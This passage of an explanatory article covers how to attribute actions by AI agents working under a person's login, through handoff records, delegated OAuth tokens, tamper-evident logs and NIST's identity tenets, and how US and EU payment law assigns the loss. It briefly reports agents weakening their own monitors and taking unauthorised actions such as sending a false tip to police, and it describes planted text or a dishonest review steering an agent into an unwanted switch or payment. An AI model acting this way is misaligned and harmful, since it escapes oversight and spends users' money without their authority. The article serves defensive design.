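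The companies also have no common reference number for the errand, so an investigator has to match their records by time, which is reliable only if their clocks agree. Each company also holds the evidence about its own conduct. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, describes the same split in business, where the vendor of a hosted agent holds the record of what the agent did and the affected company holds the logs of the systems it used. The piece advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence.

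The account holder has the least to go on. She can read the conversation with the agent, unless she has deleted it.

### Agents working under a person's name

Businesses already have this problem in higher-stakes work. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a group of identity specialists calls credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members reported that private equity firms had AI assistants examine possible acquisitions while logged in to email and document systems as partners, and that insurance companies had agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs recorded the agents' work as a person's.

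Sharing a login also weakens the tools that look for stolen accounts, because they are designed for accounts used by one person with fairly steady habits. If an adjuster's account normally handles 30 claims a day and an agent starts to handle 3,000, the security team can't easily tell whether someone has stolen the account. After a few weeks the team may treat 3,000 as normal, and a thief who uses the account will no longer stand out.

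These reports are second-hand and name no firms, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. The group also develops the kind of standards it recommends as a remedy. Its claim that investigators "cannot determine" who was responsible is too strong as a general rule. In the household's case, the network address and the provider's record narrow the possibilities, although the supplier's log alone would not.

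NIST says credential sharing weakens non-repudiation, which means having enough proof of who did something that they can't credibly deny it later. It considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health records. An agent on a person's own computer can cause the same problem without receiving a password, because it runs commands under the account of whoever is logged in. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, says the log then doesn't show whether the employee acted, an agent acted for her, or the agent took a route nobody expected.

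A secure form or a credential broker doesn't show the supplier who acted, because the supplier still receives a correct password followed by clicks in the customer's session. Signed agent traffic helps a little, because the supplier's log can then show that the requests came through ChatGPT's browser. But if a person takes over that browser, her clicks presumably carry the same signature, so the log shows which browser was used for the switch but not who was controlling it.

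### What a handoff record should contain

The agent's provider is in the best position to record a handoff, because its software knows when control changes. A sufficient record for the disputed errand might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Move us to a cheaper plan", with a reference number | Whether the switch was part of the request |
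| Reason for stopping | The login page required a texted code | Whether the agent needed a person |
| What the person saw | The text of the request and the address reported by the browser | Whether she could have noticed a wrong website |
| Who acted, and the proof | The account holder, who unlocked the provider's app with a passkey | Whether the right person took over |
| Human control | 14:13:05 to 14:18:20 | Who had the browser at 14:16 |
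| State before | Code page open; contract not yet visible | Where the task had stopped |
| State after | Account page open; two-year plan active | What the agent found when it resumed |
| Authority returned | May read the plan and consumption; must ask before changing the contract | What the agent could do next |

The provider needs its own proof of who took over. The texted code identifies the account holder to the supplier, but the provider can't use it to tell who is looking at the live view. If a developer sends the link by email and asks for no further proof, anyone who can read the email can open the link.

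An investigator can't compare the account before and after a login using only what the agent saw, because the agent can't see the contract until somebody has signed in. Its first view of the account comes after the period in dispute. The new plan was on the screen at 14:18, but the household could have joined it three minutes or three months earlier. The investigator needs the supplier's contract history to find out when it joined.

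The provider could close most of the gap at 14:16 by labelling each click as human or automated. Its software has to process both input from the live view and commands from the agent, so it can record where each click came from without recording any text. A line such as "14:16:02, human, button 'Confirm plan'" would answer the main question in the dispute. The software that runs the browser should write these lines, because a mistaken or deceived model can get them wrong if it writes them afterwards. The model's explanation of why it stopped is still useful, as long as the record marks it as the model's.

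The provider's rule that the agent must ask first doesn't bind the supplier's website, so the last field should state both what the agent had permission to do and what the session let it do.

OpenID Foundation specialists recommend that companies log a different set of fields for agents that use tokens: who issued the token, which agent received it, which person the request came from, what the token allowed and for how long, whether the token's permissions were reduced as one agent passed work to another, and whether the service allowed the action. These fields would let an investigator trace a permission from the person to the final action. They don't cover periods when a person controls the agent's browser, so a product that offers both tokens and takeovers needs both sets of fields.

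### Tokens that name the person and the agent

If the supplier has an API, its own log can distinguish the account holder from her agent. The usual tool is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020. It lets a program trade one token for another that is better suited to the next step:

1. The agent's software sends the supplier's token server a "subject token", which represents the account holder, and an "actor token", which represents the agent.
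2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this person. The subject token can help by naming the permitted agent in a field called `may_act`.
3. The server issues a new token that names both of them.
4. The agent presents the new token to the API, which can write both names in its log.

The contents of the new token might look like this, leaving out the signature and the expiry time:

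```
{
  "iss": "https://login.supplier.example",
  "aud": "https://api.supplier.example",
  "sub": "household-4471",
  "scope": "read_consumption",
  "act": { "sub": "errand-agent.example" }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the API that should accept it. `sub` identifies the customer who owns the account, and `act` identifies the agent using it. When the customer logs in on her own laptop, her session has no `act` field. The supplier can therefore tell her clicks from the agent's requests, which it couldn't do while both used the same cookie.

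A service can support Token Exchange without providing this benefit, because the standard also allows impersonation. The server may issue a token that contains only the customer's name, so the API can't detect the agent. A company that wants usable logs has to require delegation, the version in which the token also identifies the actor.

The `act` field can also contain another `act` field. If the household's general assistant passes the errand to an energy specialist, the specialist appears as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside as the previous one. Under the standard, an API decides whether to allow a request based only on the customer and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed just for information.

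OpenID Foundation contributors say that existing token formats don't cleanly represent a request that passes from a person through several agents, and that the last service may see only the last agent. The nested field was designed for such a chain, so the format is only part of the problem. Every server along the way also has to preserve the names, and a service will log a false history if a server it trusts sends one. NIST points to a newer proposal, Transaction Tokens, that would carry a request's context along the whole chain.

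A name such as "errand-agent.example" may also be too vague. If the provider replaced the model, an investigator would need to know whether the old or new version made the switch. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model, and rechecking that identity at every critical operation. Even this may not distinguish two copies of the same agent with different instructions. The OpenID group therefore separates five identities. For the household, these would be the agent's software, the copy that ran that afternoon, the instructions it was following, whoever held the credential, and the account holder it was acting for.

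### Records that nobody can quietly change

A detailed log is of little use in a dispute if the company that keeps it can rewrite it unnoticed. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, usually by linking each entry to the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the previous fingerprint to the new record before calculating the next fingerprint. If someone changes the entry for 14:16 from "automated" to "human", that entry's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

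The company that runs the log could change an entry and then recalculate all the fingerprints. To make this detectable, it has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals, such as an auditor or the account holder. Emailing her the current fingerprint at 14:20 would expose any later change to entries made before then. The method can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, or that the software recorded everything it should have.

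The agent also must not be able to write to the log. TechRadar reports that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends keeping the record the receiving system creates out of the agent's reach.

Companies then have to keep the logs long enough for someone to discover the problem. The same piece lists delays in noticing or reporting agents' unauthorised actions, including 72 days for a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia, and 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach. A household billed every three months might take about as long to discover an unwanted plan, and a provider that deletes its records after 30 days would no longer have any to show the customer.

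### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out what an identity system for agents should do. Harold Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets treat each agent as accountable in its own right, separate from the person it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Under the tenets, an agent should have as little access as possible, for a limited time, and the organisation should be able to withdraw that access. People should get involved when the stakes rise. A tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter should record what it does.

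Another idea is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. If the dishonest salesman's review persuades the household's agent that it should switch plans, that decision shouldn't affect the system that grants permission. Security engineers call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its authority on behalf of somebody who has none. According to Biometric Update, stopping such an attack takes several of the tenets together, including delegation, limited access and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

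The tenets go well beyond what NIST had settled in February, when its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) left open how a company might identify its agents and what metadata that would require. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reported that one aim was to trace each action to the agent and then to the person who had delegated the authority. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses.

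The ten tenets are design goals, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. The agency plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. Guidance of this kind is voluntary for private companies, such as an electricity supplier, though a court or an insurer might eventually treat it as a measure of reasonable care.

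### What the records reveal about people

The details that settle a dispute can also expose the person they are about. A full recording of the takeover would show whether she switched the plan, but the provider's archive would then also contain her password and everything else she did. NIST lists logs among the places where credentials are often left unprotected.

A list of pages and labelled clicks, with no typed text, seems the better compromise, provided that the provider removes personal details from the page addresses. The account holder would lose very little evidence, since contract disputes rarely depend on exactly what someone typed.

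If a fingerprint replaces the typed text, someone may still be able to work out the text. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so a computer can calculate the fingerprint of each one and find the match almost immediately. The same applies to a PIN or a weak password. A fingerprint of a whole screenshot is much harder to reverse, so the account holder could keep the picture on her own device and the provider could keep only the fingerprint. If she later produced the picture, a matching fingerprint would show that she hadn't altered it.

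Event records still show when a person answers her phone, which accounts she has and how quickly she approves requests. An employer that keeps them for security could also use them to judge its staff. A supplier that receives a token naming the agent learns that the customer has software looking for cheaper plans, which she might prefer to keep private. A provider could limit some of this by deleting screenshots within days and keeping the short list of events for a year, unless the user asks for earlier deletion.

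### Who is bound by the contract

Who clicked and who has to pay are separate questions. The law on delegation is well developed, but a panel on liability at a FIDO conference heard that it was written with estate agents and other human representatives in mind, according to Biometric Update. If a human representative exceeds his instructions, the customer may still be bound if the supplier had good reason to think he had her permission. She can then try to recover the loss from him. An AI agent has no money and isn't a person in law, so she would have to pursue its provider, whose terms may limit what it owes her.

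Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned. The supplier therefore can't lose simply because software clicked the button. The Act leaves open when a misunderstanding by the customer's own agent counts as her action. Lawyers could argue either side if she told the agent to find a cheaper plan and it chose a two-year one.

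In the European Union, consumers who sign an electricity contract online generally have 14 days to cancel it without giving a reason. If the account holder had noticed the switch within that time, she could have cancelled without proving who made it. After six weeks, the period has normally ended, unless the supplier failed to tell her about the right to cancel. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, probably won't help her either. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses such as an overpriced contract.

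### Unauthorized payments in the United States

The €40 exit fee also raises the question of payment law, which has its own rules about unauthorized transactions. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and she receives no benefit from it. If she reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft, she can lose at most $50. If she takes longer, the limit rises to $500. If she still hasn't reported it 60 days after the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, she may lose the full amount of any later transfers that a report would have prevented.

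As an exception, if the customer gives somebody her card or login, his transfers count as authorized until she tells the bank that he may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this exception even when he exceeds her instructions. The table applies these rules to four cases.

| What happened | Who bears the loss under Regulation E | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A forged page collected her bank login, and the forger moved money | Mostly the bank, if she reports it in time | Settled |
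| She gave her brother the login, and he moved more than she allowed | She does, until she has told the bank to stop him | Settled |
| She gave her agent the login, and it misunderstood the amount | Depends on whether she gave access to a "person" | Open to argument |
| Planted text led her agent to pay a stranger | Depends on that, and on who "initiated" the payment | Open to argument |

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank could therefore argue that the agent's provider is a person to whom the customer gave her login, and that she bears the loss just as she would if she had given it to her brother. She could answer that the provider never received authority to use her account for itself, that she was using a tool, and that neither she nor anyone she trusted chose to pay the stranger. Her argument looks stronger when an outsider caused the payment by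 planting text than when the payment was a plain mistake.

The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorized, so the quality of the records matters. If a log shows only a correct login, a court couldn't tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief made the payment. A handoff record might help either side, because it could show that she never entered or changed the amount, but also that she gave the agent the login.

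Biometric Update reports that Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on the FIDO panel, said credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. Those rules generally limit a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorized if whoever used the card had apparent authority, meaning the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable to believe that person or agent had permission. A merchant could argue that storing a card in an agent's browser gives the agent apparent authority. Rinearson welcomed the industry's work on evidence but expected that long-term trust would also need regulation.

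### Strong authentication in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed. Most online payments also require strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs of different kinds, drawn from something the payer knows, something she has and something she is. For a remote payment, the proof must be tied to the amount and the recipient, so the payer's banking app would show "€40 to the electricity supplier" before she approves.

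This protects her in a way that the supplier's bare six-digit code doesn't. If the agent tries to pay €400, the bank's app shows €400 and she can refuse. If she approves without reading, the bank has good evidence that she agreed, whatever the agent told her.

When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the EU's payment services directive requires the bank to prove that the authentication worked and that it recorded the payment correctly. A record of the payment instrument being used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, apart from up to €50 in some cases of theft. But the customer bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her credentials, whereas under Regulation E in the US, carelessness can't raise the limits on her loss. Whether it is grossly negligent to type a banking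 password into an agent's browser is unsettled. The answer could well depend on whether she used a secure form that the provider recommended or pasted the password into a chat after a warning not to.

The directive already contains a model for separating customers from the software that acts for them. A company that offers to start payments from people's bank accounts needs a licence and has to identify itself to the bank each time. The bank's records then show that a third party made the request on the customer's behalf. It is arguable whether a company whose general-purpose agent clicks through a banking website needs the same licence. If it does, such agents would have to stop appearing to the bank as its customers.

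These rules cover the payment, not the electricity contract behind it. If the supplier collected the €40 by direct debit, the account holder usually has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund, and she doesn't have to give a reason. The supplier may still claim that she owes the fee.

### Whether the website has to let the agent in

The supplier in the dispute so far has at least tolerated the agent, but Amazon objected to Perplexity's agent and sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. Amazon complained that the agent, which runs in Perplexity's Comet browser, entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. The suit relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity replied that the agent acts on the user's instructions and should have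 the same access as the user.

In March 2026 the judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction blocking Comet's access to customers' accounts. She distinguished the customers' permission, which Comet had, from Amazon's, which it lacked. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. A preliminary injunction reflects a judge's early view of which side is likely to win, and neither decision settles whether customers can authorise an agent to enter their accounts when the website objects.

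The electricity supplier could raise the same objection, even if the account holder approved every step. A victory for Amazon would strengthen websites' control over agents, but it could also give developers a commercial reason not to identify their agents. A supplier can block an agent much more easily if the agent's requests or tokens include its name, and an agent that looks like an ordinary customer may get through. If developers left the name out, the supplier could not use it to identify who switched the plan at 14:16.
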